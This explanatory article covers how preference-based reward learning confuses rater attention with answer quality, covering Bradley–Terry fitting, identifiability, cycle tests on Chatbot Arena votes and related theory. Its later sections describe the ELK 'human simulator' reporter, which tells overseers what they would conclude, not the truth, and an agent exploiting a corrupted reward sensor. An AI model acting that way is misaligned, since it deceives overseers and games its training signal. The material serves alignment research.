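# Which assumptions let learning from human feedback separate what raters noticed from how good an answer is

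## What would it mean to separate what a rater noticed from how good an answer is?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their output. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for a good result, such as a helpful reply or a fair summary, but people can still compare two attempts and pick the better one. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and it is still one of the steps developers use to turn a raw language model, which only continues a text, into an assistant. Every judgment used in training reflects both how good the answer was and how much of that the rater noticed.

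### From votes to a trained system

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. People (the raters) then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer with a single number. Finally, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model replaces the raters in this last step, a flaw they never penalized may not lower an answer's score.

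Preference data are records of which of two answers a rater judged better. Some developers collect more detail. Lambert describes an early eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, which its designers still reduced to a plain win or loss before training. Language models now make many of these judgments, but people still make some of them. Lambert reports that leading companies treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and OpenAI lists material from users and human trainers among the training data for GPT-5.6. An AI rater can overlook a flaw too, so the problem arises with both kinds of rater.

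To get from wins and losses to scores, the developer needs a rule that links the two. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, then

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of choosing answer A over answer B is 50% when their scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when A leads by two. The rule is simpler in log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B. The log odds equal the difference in scores, r_A − r_B. A 75% chance of choosing A means odds of three to one and log odds of about 1.1, and an even split means log odds of zero.

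Training uses this rule to infer scores from raters' choices. For each pair, the developer computes the probability that the current scores give to the rater's actual choice, and takes its negative logarithm as the loss. Suppose the rater chose A, but the reward model scored A half a point below B. The formula gives that choice a 38% chance, so the loss is 0.97. If the model had scored A two points above B, the loss would have been 0.13. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss over all pairs.

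This procedure uses only the rater's choices, and nothing in it refers to the quality of an answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the score as a summary of whatever aspects of the answer the rater used, and the reward model as a proxy. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that raters work under instructions and time pressure and may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

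### Close or hidden

Suppose a hundred raters compare two answers to a question about the dose of a medicine, and they split 52 to 48. Both answers may be correct and about equally good, differing only in wording. Or one answer may have a misplaced decimal point that few raters noticed. In that case, the raters who missed the error chose more or less at random, and the few who caught it shifted the vote slightly toward the correct answer.

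Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives the two answers nearly equal scores in both cases. That is correct in the first case, but in the second it means the reward model scores a tenfold overdose about as high as the correct dose.

Hidden differences are common, and better-motivated raters would still miss some of them. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that limited time, attention or care can leave raters in effect unable to see information in front of them. They also cite an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time.

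### Two small models

Two formulas are enough to state the problem exactly. The comparison model, which is Xing's, extends Bradley–Terry:

log odds = η + βΔ

Here Δ is the real difference in quality between the two answers. The nonnegative multiplier β represents attention, or how strongly that difference affects the rater's judgment. At β = 0, it has no effect on the choice. The term η is the default, a lean towards one answer that does not depend on quality and may come from the answers' order, format or length. When η = 0 and β = 1, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry with quality as the score.

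Xing takes the form of this formula from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people ration their attention because taking in information is hard. There, β is the inverse of that difficulty, so it is high for easy checks and low for laborious ones. The theory motivates the formula but doesn't strictly imply it, and Xing presents the formula as a simplification. The simplification is coarse because β combines attention, effort and ability, so a rater who reads every word of a proof but can't follow it also has a low β.

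Here are three quite different situations that produce the same vote.

| Situation | Δ | β | η | Log odds | Share choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal answers, full attention | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| Large difference, hardly noticed | 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| Large difference, half noticed, but the worse answer is longer and raters lean towards length | 2 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 52.5% |

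The flaw model covers a simpler task, in which a rater reads one answer at a time and flags it if something is wrong:

flag rate = flaw rate × noticing rate

The flaw rate is the share of answers that contain a flaw. The noticing rate is the share of flawed answers whose flaw the rater notices. Suppose a rater reads 1,000 answers and flags 180. It could be that 180 answers had a flaw and the rater noticed every one, or that 300 had a flaw and the rater noticed 60% of them. The record would be the same in both cases, with 180 flags and 820 passes. The noticing rate may also be lower than 60%. In an experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, people checking summaries noticed fewer than half of the flaws. If the rater did no better, 180 flags would mean more than 360 flawed answers.

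This model leaves out false alarms, where a rater flags an answer that has nothing wrong with it. Including them would add another unknown, and so another way to get 180.

One formula multiplies β by Δ, and the other multiplies the flaw rate by the noticing rate. The data determine at most these products, and in the comparison model not even that, because the choices also depend on η. Xing proves that choices alone do not determine the separate parts.

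### What unlimited data would settle

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its exact value. If the data and assumptions only narrow it to a range, the quantity is partially identified.

In the running example, the flag rate of 18% is identifiable, meaning that with enough answers anyone can measure it as precisely as they like. The flaw rate isn't identifiable from the flags, which are consistent with any rate from 18%, if raters notice every flaw, up to 100%. An assumption about the rater narrows this range. If the developer knows from some other source that raters notice at least 60% of flaws, the flaw rate is between 18% and 30%. If the developer knows that they notice exactly 60%, the flaw rate is identifiable and equals 30%. Even counting flags as flaws assumes something about raters, namely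 that they notice every flaw.

A range is sometimes enough to make a decision. A developer who will not release a system with more than 15% flawed answers can reject it based on the 18% alone. A developer whose limit is 25% cannot decide, even after learning that raters notice at least 60% of flaws.

Collecting more data would not solve this problem. If raters flag 180 of 1,000 answers, the flag rate is between about 15.6% and 20.4%, with a 95% margin of error. With 100,000 answers and the same proportion of flags, that margin shrinks to about a quarter of a percentage point on either side, but the flaw rate could still be anywhere from 18% to 100%.

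*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) treats the probability that raters prefer one answer to another as the target of learning, and keeps it separate from how good the answers are. If some set of scores can reproduce those probabilities, Bradley–Terry training finds those scores given enough data. The amount needed depends on how lopsided the choices are and how well the comparisons link the answers to one another. These results cover the step from a finite sample to the true choice probabilities. Collecting more labels does not help with the further step from those probabilities to quality.

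Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preference data have the reverse. This seems fair for careless mistakes, which can favour either answer and so average out. But missing a flaw always favours the flawed answer, so it acts like a bias whether the rater is a human or an AI.

### Which losses matter

Some of the ambiguity that preference data leave about the reward does not matter. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that many reward functions can fit the same data equally well, even in the limit of infinite data, and examine how this ambiguity affects the tasks a developer wants the reward for.

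Losing the zero point of the score is harmless. As Pukdee and colleagues note, adding a constant to every score leaves all the differences unchanged, so the predicted choices stay the same. An answer that scores 7 against a rival's 5 has the same predicted chance of being chosen as one that scores 2 against 0. Losing the scale is nearly as harmless. If β is the same in every comparison and there is no default, the fitted scores are quality multiplied by β. Because β is positive, the scores rank answers in the same order as quality does. The scale does affect training, where developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. Larger scores count for more against that penalty, but developers can correct for this by changing the penalty's weight.

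Flag counts can rank two AI systems wrongly if the rater notices a larger share of the flaws in one than in the other. Suppose each system gives 1,000 answers. The first writes polished prose, and the rater notices only 60% of its flawed answers and flags 180. The second system's flaws are so blatant that the rater notices all of them and flags 200 answers. The first system then has 300 flawed answers and the second has 200, so a developer who chooses the system with fewer flags picks the worse one.

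Casper and colleagues give an example in which raters compare two types of action. Type A is always worth 1, and raters always see this. Type B is worth 10, but raters recognize this in only 40% of cases and take its value to be 0 in the other 60%. A therefore wins 60% of the comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model scores it about 0.4 higher than B, and training pushes the system towards A. Changing the zero point or the scale of the scores does not rank B above A.

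### Quality when people disagree

All this assumes that an answer has a quality for the rater to notice or miss. Xing defines that quality as the value a rater would assign "after processing all reward-relevant information under the intended criterion", meaning the standard the rater is supposed to apply. Quality in this sense depends on someone's values.

People with different values can read the same two answers with perfect care and still choose differently, for example because one likes bluntness and another wants warmth. A developer can treat quality as relative to each rater, write down a standard and ask everyone to apply it, or average over people. Each approach has drawbacks. Lambert lists as an open question whether paid raters follow the instructions or their own values, and Casper and colleagues argue that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society, because in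 practice the majority's preferences prevail. Separating attention from quality addresses only the part of a judgment that the same rater, with the same values, would revise on seeing more. That includes the judgment of the rater who missed the decimal point, but not a choice based on a preference for bluntness.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes a similar distinction between noise, which comes from lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, and signal, which comes from personal beliefs and experience. Researchers can partly test this distinction by showing raters more information and seeing which judgments they change. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of factual errors in AI-written medical text, expert adjudicators judge a passage, read earlier checkers' comments, and then explicitly revise their own verdict. *VariErr NLI* (2024) had four annotators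 label whether one sentence follows from another in 500 items and explain each label. The same annotators then judged whether each explanation made sense, including their own, without being told who wrote it. The anonymity matters because people also change their minds to please a colleague.

When annotators review their disagreements, they find that some come from details one of them missed and others from differing interpretations. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic online comments, annotators had given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and stopped counting compatible answers as disagreements, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from differing interpretations that each side accepted as valid, so a closer reading would probably not have resolved them. In *Are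 LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), by contrast, two experts labelled texts separately, discussed the cases on which they differed, and ended in almost complete agreement. Of the labels they changed, 69.3% changed in the same direction, which the paper takes as a sign that contradictions are hard to find and that not everyone catches them at first. Because the experts discussed only the cases on which they had differed, they did not revisit any contradiction that both had missed.

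## Why can preference labels alone not tell the two apart?

Even with unlimited votes on a pair of answers, a developer learns only the log odds, η + βΔ, which gives one equation with three unknowns.

### Any ranking can fit the votes

Xing turns this observation into a theorem. Take any quality scores v for the answers, however absurd, and any nonnegative attention levels β. For each pair of answers i and j with observed log odds ℓ_ij, set the default to

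η_ij = ℓ_ij − β_ij(v_i − v_j)

Putting this default back into the comparison model gives exactly ℓ_ij, so the invented scores predict every choice as well as the true scores do.

In the earlier example of two answers about the dose of a medicine, 52 of 100 raters chose the correct one. The log odds are 0.08, which is consistent with all of these explanations.

| Explanation | Δ (correct answer minus wrong one) | β | η |
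|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer is much better, but raters hardly notice | 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| The correct answer is much better and raters notice, but they lean strongly towards the other one | 2 | 1 | −1.92 |
| The wrong answer is much better and raters notice, but they lean strongly towards the correct one | −2 | 1 | 2.08 |
| Quality has no effect on the vote | any value | 0 | 0.08 |

Everyone would reject the third explanation, but they would do so using knowledge about medicine and raters that isn't in the votes.

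Comparing more answers does not help, because each new pair can have its own attention level and its own default. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so the developer can measure 45 log odds, but there are 99 unknowns: 45 attention levels, 45 defaults and nine quality differences (measured from the tenth answer). Xing adds that neither a larger reward model nor a Bayesian prior (a starting belief about which scores are likely) can solve the problem by itself. A prior can make a method settle on one ranking, but when several rankings fit the votes equally well, the prior determines which one, not the votes.

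### With no defaults, majorities fix the order

Suppose the developer randomizes the order of the answers, matches their length and format, and is then willing to assume that every default is zero. The attention level for each pair must now be

β_ij = ℓ_ij / (v_i − v_j)

Attention can't be negative, so the answer that most raters prefer must have the higher score. An exactly even split doesn't rule out any ranking, because zero attention (β = 0) would explain it whatever the scores are.

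For example, suppose A beats B by 60% to 40%, B beats C by 70% to 30%, and A beats C by 55% to 45%. These results establish the order A, B, C but not the sizes of the differences. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit if attention (β) is 0.41 for the first pair, 0.85 for the second and 0.10 for the third. Scores of 100, 1 and 0 also fit, with much lower attention in both pairs that include A. The difference matters if the developer must choose between a system that always gives B and one that gives A half the time and C the other half. The two systems have the same average score under the first set of scores, but the mixed system's average is 50 times as high under the second.

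The assumption of zero defaults can also fail in a detectable way. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no scores fit all three results. But this check misses a steady lean towards longer answers if it produces a consistent ranking from longest to shortest. Even when every majority is right, Bradley–Terry training can get the order wrong if attention varies between pairs.

Defaults could remain even after removing the effects of order, length and format. In the example from Casper and colleagues, most raters fail to recognize that type B is better, and type A wins 60% of comparisons. With a nonnegative β, the comparison model can produce that result only if it includes a default of at least 0.4 in favour of A. So when most raters misjudge something in the same direction, the model can only represent their mistake as a default.

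*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that raters' inconsistencies in two datasets leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Some flips may reflect a change in whose values counted, and the verdicts concerned harm, not which of two answers was better. Still, the finding makes it risky to assume that raters' errors cancel out.

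### Only the product is visible

Xing also proves a local version of the result for small changes in the unknowns. It uses Fisher information, which measures how much the probabilities of the data change when an unknown quantity changes slightly. If they change a lot, a few votes are enough to detect the change in the unknown.

For one vote with a known default, the Fisher information about Δ and β is a two-by-two matrix with rows (β², βΔ) and (βΔ, Δ²), all multiplied by q(1 − q), where q is the chance of choosing the first answer. The second row is the first multiplied by Δ/β, so the matrix has rank one, which means the votes give information about only the product of Δ and β. If Δ goes up by 1% and β goes down by 1%, their product stays practically the same, and so does the chance of every vote. A thousand votes on the same pair multiply every entry by a thousand but leave the rank at one.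 If the default is also unknown, the matrix is three by three, and its rank is still one.

If the developer knew β, one vote would carry β²q(1 − q) of information about Δ. In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, β is 1 and a vote is most informative when the pair is close to an even split, which is a reason for the usual advice to send raters the pairs the reward model is least certain about. But at β = 0.05, a vote on an evenly split pair carries only 1/400 as much information as it would at β = 1, so a developer who follows that advice may spend much of the budget on differences that raters can't see. With no attention and no default, every vote is a coin flip, which is as unpredictable as a vote can be but contains no information about quality.

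### How many votes would it take?

Now give the developer every advantage. The default is zero, β is known, and the only question is which answer is better. The quality difference is either δ or −δ. Xing shows that keeping the chance of a wrong verdict at or below α requires at least

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

votes. Take a large difference, δ = 2, and an error rate of 5%. At β = 0.5, the formula gives a minimum of four votes. At β = 0.05 the minimum is 324, and at β = 0.005 it is 32,400. Cutting attention by a factor of ten raises the minimum by a factor of a hundred.

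At β = 0.05, the task is like telling a coin that lands heads 52.5% of the time from one that lands heads 47.5% of the time. The formula gives only a lower limit on the number of votes needed. Going with the majority would take about 1,080 votes to be right 95% of the time.

Reward models learn from many related pairs, so a developer doesn't need to buy hundreds of votes on each one. But Xing proves a similar bound for picking the right reward function from a list of candidates. In that setting, information adds up across all the votes, and each low-attention vote contributes an amount proportional to β². The bound holds even if the developer chooses each comparison based on earlier votes. Helping raters see the difference is far more effective. If showing them the standard dose raised β from 0.05 to 0.5, the minimum for the single pair would fall from 324 votes to four.

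### Does the simplest explanation win?

Some of the explanations in the table for the medicine example look contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine whether favouring simplicity could identify the right explanation. Their setting is broader than votes on pairs of answers. They suppose that an observer already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, which they call the person's policy, so further observation would add nothing.

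The observer wants to split the policy into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which is the procedure that turns those wants into actions, including all the person's biases and mistakes. In the comparison model, quality corresponds to the reward function, while β and η describe the planner.

Any reward function can fit any policy, because one possible planner produces that policy whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann list three degenerate ways of this kind to split a policy into a planner and a reward, and a fourth that reverses the true split.

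| Reward function | Planner | What it would mean for a rater |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Follows the policy regardless of the reward | The rater wants nothing and votes out of habit |
| 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | The rater wants to cast exactly these votes and never makes a mistake |
| −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | The rater hates casting exactly these votes and does so every time |
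| The true reward with its sign reversed | The true planner, which first reverses the sign of its input | The rater wants bad answers but chooses as if wanting good ones |

Armstrong and Mindermann compare how simple these splits are using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

They prove the first step. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no split that fits can be much simpler than the policy. The first three splits in the table need only a program for the policy and a few extra lines, so they are among the simplest that fit, at least in any programming language where those lines are short.

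For the second step, they argue that the split people would recognize as correct is more complex. It has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. What counts as irrational also differs between cultures, and the same person can change their mind about it. A correct split would therefore need information that behaviour alone does not provide. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer goals from behaviour.

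This second step is much weaker, and the paper presents it only as a conjecture. The correct split may be very long and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, because human behaviour is complicated and people's goals and biases help to cause it. Containing more information also does not always require a longer program. A short program that prints a million digits of π specifies a method as well as the digits, yet it is far shorter than the list of digits. The long search for a simple method shows that one is hard to find, but a short program can be hard to find too.

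The reversed split is a problem even if the second step fails. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it is close in complexity to the true split, because reversing the signs takes only a short piece of code. A small difference in complexity can still matter. A standard simplicity prior halves the weight of an explanation for each extra bit of length, so a ten-bit advantage would favour one split by about a thousand to one. But the theorem does not establish which split has the advantage, and small differences in length depend on the choice of programming language. What makes a language reasonable for this purpose is an open problem.

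Taking running time into account does not remove the degenerate splits, because a planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because each of the first three splits has one part that is almost trivial.

### What a learner can lose

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) calculate how much this kind of ambiguity can worsen the performance of a system that has to act. They consider an agent whose observed reward in each situation may differ from the true reward. In RLHF, a high score for an answer with an unnoticed flaw would be a corrupted reward in this sense.

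"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" defines regret as how much less true reward an agent collects than the best policy chosen with knowledge of the true reward. Its "no free lunch" theorem shows that if any true reward function and any pattern of corruption are possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and in the mirror world every true reward r becomes 1 − r. The corruption also changes, so that the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds. Since the agent can't distinguish the worlds, it acts the same in both. At each step its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so a higher reward in one means an equally lower reward in the other.

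A system can write in style A, which has an observed reward of 0.9, or style B, which has an observed reward of 0.2. If the observed rewards are accurate, A is better by 0.7. If each true reward is instead one minus the observed reward, A is worth 0.1 and B is worth 0.8, so B is better by 0.7. A system that always chooses A has a regret of zero in the first case and 0.7 in the second, and always choosing B reverses those numbers. Choosing by coin toss gives an average regret of 0.35 in both cases, and no strategy has a lower worst-case average.

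Distrusting high rewards would not help. Everitt and colleagues imagine a household robot that gets the maximum reward for standing in the shower because water has short-circuited its sensor. The robot could treat this reward as corrupt and bake cakes instead, but as far as it can tell, the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one.

### Predicting the rater or reporting the truth

A learner might also have the information to tell that an answer is bad and still be trained to say what a rater would say. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine this possibility in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge the plans by the predicted video. Some plans let a thief take the diamond but tamper with the camera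 so that the video looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some form have predicted the tampering.

The developers therefore train an additional component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The reporter has access to the system's internal computations, and people who watch the video and see the planned actions provide its training labels. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds the information about the diamond in the system's computations and puts it into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and answers with that.

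If the training questions are all easy enough for people to answer correctly, the human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers and have the same loss. Their answers differ only later, when a plan is good enough to fool people. If people make mistakes in the training data, the human simulator has the lower loss. For example, if they answer 50 of 10,000 questions wrongly, a perfect human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator misses 50.

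The same thing happens with preference data. In the medicine example, a reward model that predicts the 52% vote exactly has an average loss of 0.69. If it scored the correct answer two points above the other, to reflect the real difference in quality, it would predict an 88% vote and its average loss would rise to 1.09, so training would push the scores back together.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the direct translator. One is to have a person plan the tampering and then label the result, since that person knows what happened. This would penalize a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer who checks every trick a person could think of. The second reporter could still miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands.

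Penalizing complexity could also favor the direct translator while the AI system is small, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. That advantage may disappear as the system grows, since the model of human reasoning stays the same size while translating the system's internal concepts into human ones may become more complicated. Christiano and colleagues see more promise in penalizing computation time, because the direct translator can reuse computation the system has already done. They could not rule out that this would work with the right training data.

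Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The hope is that when many different situations produce the same video, the truth will vary while a human's conclusion stays the same. But a human simulator can make its answers vary too, by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the video.

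### How much would have to be assumed?

Each of these arguments allows for extreme cases. Xing's theorem lets every pair have its own default, of any size. Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, including one that always does the opposite of what the person wants. The mirror worlds of Everitt and colleagues include some in which the best actions consistently look the worst. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely, because they want methods that would still work for AI systems far more capable than people. They do not show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

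Real raters are much less perverse than these arguments allow, so fairly modest assumptions might be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann hope so too, and write that their result is "no reason for despair". They point out that people constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and that these judgments often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that did not come from observing behaviour alone. Everitt and colleagues also show that an agent can learn the true reward if corruption is limited and the agent can check the reward of one situation from several others.

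*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a reward model that gives each answer an average score and a spread, which describes how much the answer's value varies around that average. Choices between pairs of answers do not determine both quantities, but the paper proves that it is enough to add how often each answer's value exceeds two fixed thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer exceeds the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time. If the values follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, the average must be 1 and the standard deviation about 1. But if the raters who make these threshold judgments overlook a misplaced decimal point, their judgments will also overstate the value of the wrong dose. The added data therefore separate the average judgment from its spread, but do not show how far that average is from the answer's quality.

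Separating quality from attention requires assumptions about the raters. With ten answers, the developer had 45 log odds and 99 unknowns. Assuming that all defaults are zero removes 45 unknowns. Assuming that attention is the same for every pair replaces another 45 with a single number, which only sets the scale of the scores. The developer can then determine the nine remaining score differences from the 45 log odds and, in some cases, detect that the assumptions are wrong.

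## What if raters pay equal attention to every comparison?

Bradley–Terry training has no separate term for attention, so a developer who reads the fitted scores as quality assumes, usually without saying so, that β is the same in every comparison and that there are no defaults. If both assumptions hold, β only sets the scale of the scores, and the developer doesn't need to know its value.

Equal attention is a stronger demand than equal effort, because β also depends on how easy a difference is to spot.

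### Adding up log odds around a loop

Sometimes the votes can show that the assumption is false. Suppose some scores reproduce the log odds ℓ of every comparison exactly. Going from A to B to C and back to A then gives

ℓ_AB + ℓ_BC + ℓ_CA = (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

Every score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the scores cancel, as they do in a loop of any length. Xing also proves the converse, that exact scores exist if the comparisons connect all the answers and the log odds sum to zero around every loop. We can construct these scores by giving one answer a score of zero and scoring each other answer by adding up the log odds along any path from it to the zero answer. Every path gives the same score, because going out along one path and back along another makes a loop.

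This cycle test is stricter than checking whether the majorities form a circle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that scores can match the direction of every majority exactly when there is no circle. To match the sizes of the majorities as well, the loop sum must be zero. In the earlier example, where A beat B with 60% of the vote, B beat C with 70% and A beat C with 55%, the majorities agree on an order, but the loop sum is 0.41 + 0.85 − 0.20, or about 1.05. With equal attention and no defaults, A would have beaten C with 78% of the vote.

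Unequal attention usually breaks the test. Without defaults, the loop through A, B and C sums to zero only if

β_AC = [β_AB(v_A − v_B) + β_BC(v_B − v_C)] / (v_A − v_C)

So β_AC must be an average of the other two attention levels, weighted by the quality gaps. If the gaps are equal and the other two levels are 0.2 and 0.6, β_AC has to be exactly 0.4, which would normally be a coincidence.

Unequal attention can systematically produce votes that pass the test. For example, raters may easily tell a bad answer from a decent one but struggle to tell a good one from an excellent one, so that answers with qualities of 0, 1 and 4 look to them like 0, 1 and 1.5. Votes based on these perceived values pass the test and give the right order, but the best answer's fitted lead over the second is 0.5 instead of 3.

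The test also needs comparisons that form loops. When every pair among ten answers is compared, nine score differences must fit 45 log odds, which leaves 36 independent checks. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) develop formal tests for circular preferences and prove that these detect nothing when the comparisons form a tree, a network without loops. A dataset with only two answers per prompt has no loops among its answers. For example, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a release of 140,000 conversations in which each row holds one vote on two models in one conversation. Those comparisons form loops between models, but not between answers to the same prompt.

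### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

A developer can still fit Bradley–Terry scores when the loop sums are not zero. Xing gives an example with three answers of quality 2, 1 and 0, no defaults, and a small positive number ε.

| Pair | Quality difference | β | Observed log odds | Fitted log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −2ε/3 |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 8ε/3 |
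| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 10ε/3 |

At ε = 0.1, A beats each of the others with 52.5% of the vote, and B beats C with 62%. The answers might be three solutions to a maths problem. B has a subtle gap, and C is the same solution with an added arithmetic slip, which stands out when the two are side by side. A is correct but uses an unfamiliar method, and few raters can follow it well enough to see that it is better than B or C.

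Every majority is right, but the loop sum is ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no scores fit exactly. To find the best fit, suppose each pair gets the same number of votes, fix C's score at zero, and call the other two scores x (for A) and y (for B). The average loss is lowest when each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Near an even split, the chance of winning is about one half plus a quarter of the log odds, so the predicted and observed log odds must also have the same total for each answer:

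For A: (x − y) + x = ε + ε, or 2x − y = 2ε

For B: (y − x) + y = −ε + 5ε, or 2y − x = 4ε

The solution is x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3, which puts B, the second-best answer, first. The fit spreads the loop sum of 5ε evenly over the three pairs, and subtracting 5ε/3 from A's narrow lead over B turns it into a deficit.

Counting wins gives the same result. At ε = 0.1, B wins 54.9% of all its comparisons and A wins 52.5%, because B's easy win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, note that the Bradley–Terry ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that also rewards large wins over weak candidates. The reversal lasts until ε reaches about 0.6, where B beats C with 95% of the vote.

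When all votes are close to even, Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose differences are closest to the observed log odds in squared error, with each pair weighted by its share of the votes. This projects the log odds onto the set of possible score differences. Pukdee and colleagues prove a similar result that holds however lopsided the votes are. In their version, the fit minimizes the average error in the predicted choice probabilities, again weighted by how often each pair appears in the data.

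The ranking can therefore depend on which comparisons the developer collects. If A against B gets three times as many votes as each other pair, A scores 2ε/7 higher than B. If the developer never compares A with B, the scores are ε for A, 5ε for B and 0 for C. B then ranks first by 4ε, and the fit is perfect because the comparisons no longer form a loop.

In this example, it would help if the developer kept only the majority verdict on each pair and ignored the size of the majority. A would then have two wins, B one and C none. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related proof that RLHF respects majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. But at ε = 0.1 a single rater prefers B to A 47.5% of the time, so finding the majority verdict takes many votes.

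### Loops in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing applied the cycle test to public votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. The data held 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing dropped the ties, which made up 31% of the votes, kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, and took the largest group of models connected by those pairs. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Each pair gives one log odds. Only differences between scores matter, so the 32 models have 31 free scores, which leaves 43 independent cycles to test.

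Sampling noise keeps real loop sums from being exactly zero, so Xing tested whether noise alone could explain their size. Xing measured the cyclic share, which is the percentage of the log odds' total squared size that the best-fitting scores cannot reproduce, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model and used it to simulate the votes 2,000 times. The simulated cyclic share averaged 2.5% and was below 3.5% in 95% of the runs. The real share was 4.2%, and noise alone would produce a share at least that large less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008).

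The misfit is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per vote out of a possible one bit, or roughly 0.0013 after a correction for noise. But this is only weak evidence that the ranking is right, because the three-answer example with ε = 0.05 also has a misfit of about 0.0013 bits per vote, and the wrong answer still comes first there.

The result depends on how ties are counted. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the evidence weakened to p = 0.06, and it disappeared when the analysis also included pairs with few votes. Xing attributes this to many uninformative votes diluting the signal. But counting ties this way also changes the win rate more for some pairs than for others. A model with 30 wins, 20 losses and 50 ties has a 60% win rate if ties are excluded and 55% if they count as half, while the win rate for a pair without ties doesn't change. Either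 treatment could therefore create or hide part of a loop sum.

### Cycles without uneven attention

The Arena votes come from many people with many different prompts, and pooling them can produce cycles even if every user reads carefully. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives an example in which one rater ranks three options a > b > c, another ranks them b > c > a, and a third ranks them c > a > b. Each rater is consistent, yet a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, all by two votes to one. Liu and colleagues prove that with at least three raters, under a fairly general model of how their rankings vary, the probability of such a cycle approaches one as the number of answers grows.

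Xing accepts that the Arena result is consistent with uneven attention but also with other explanations. Pooling votes from different people can also make attention uneven. In a perceptual task that Xing analysed, β differed sixfold between people, and if different people vote on different pairs, attention will differ between pairs too.

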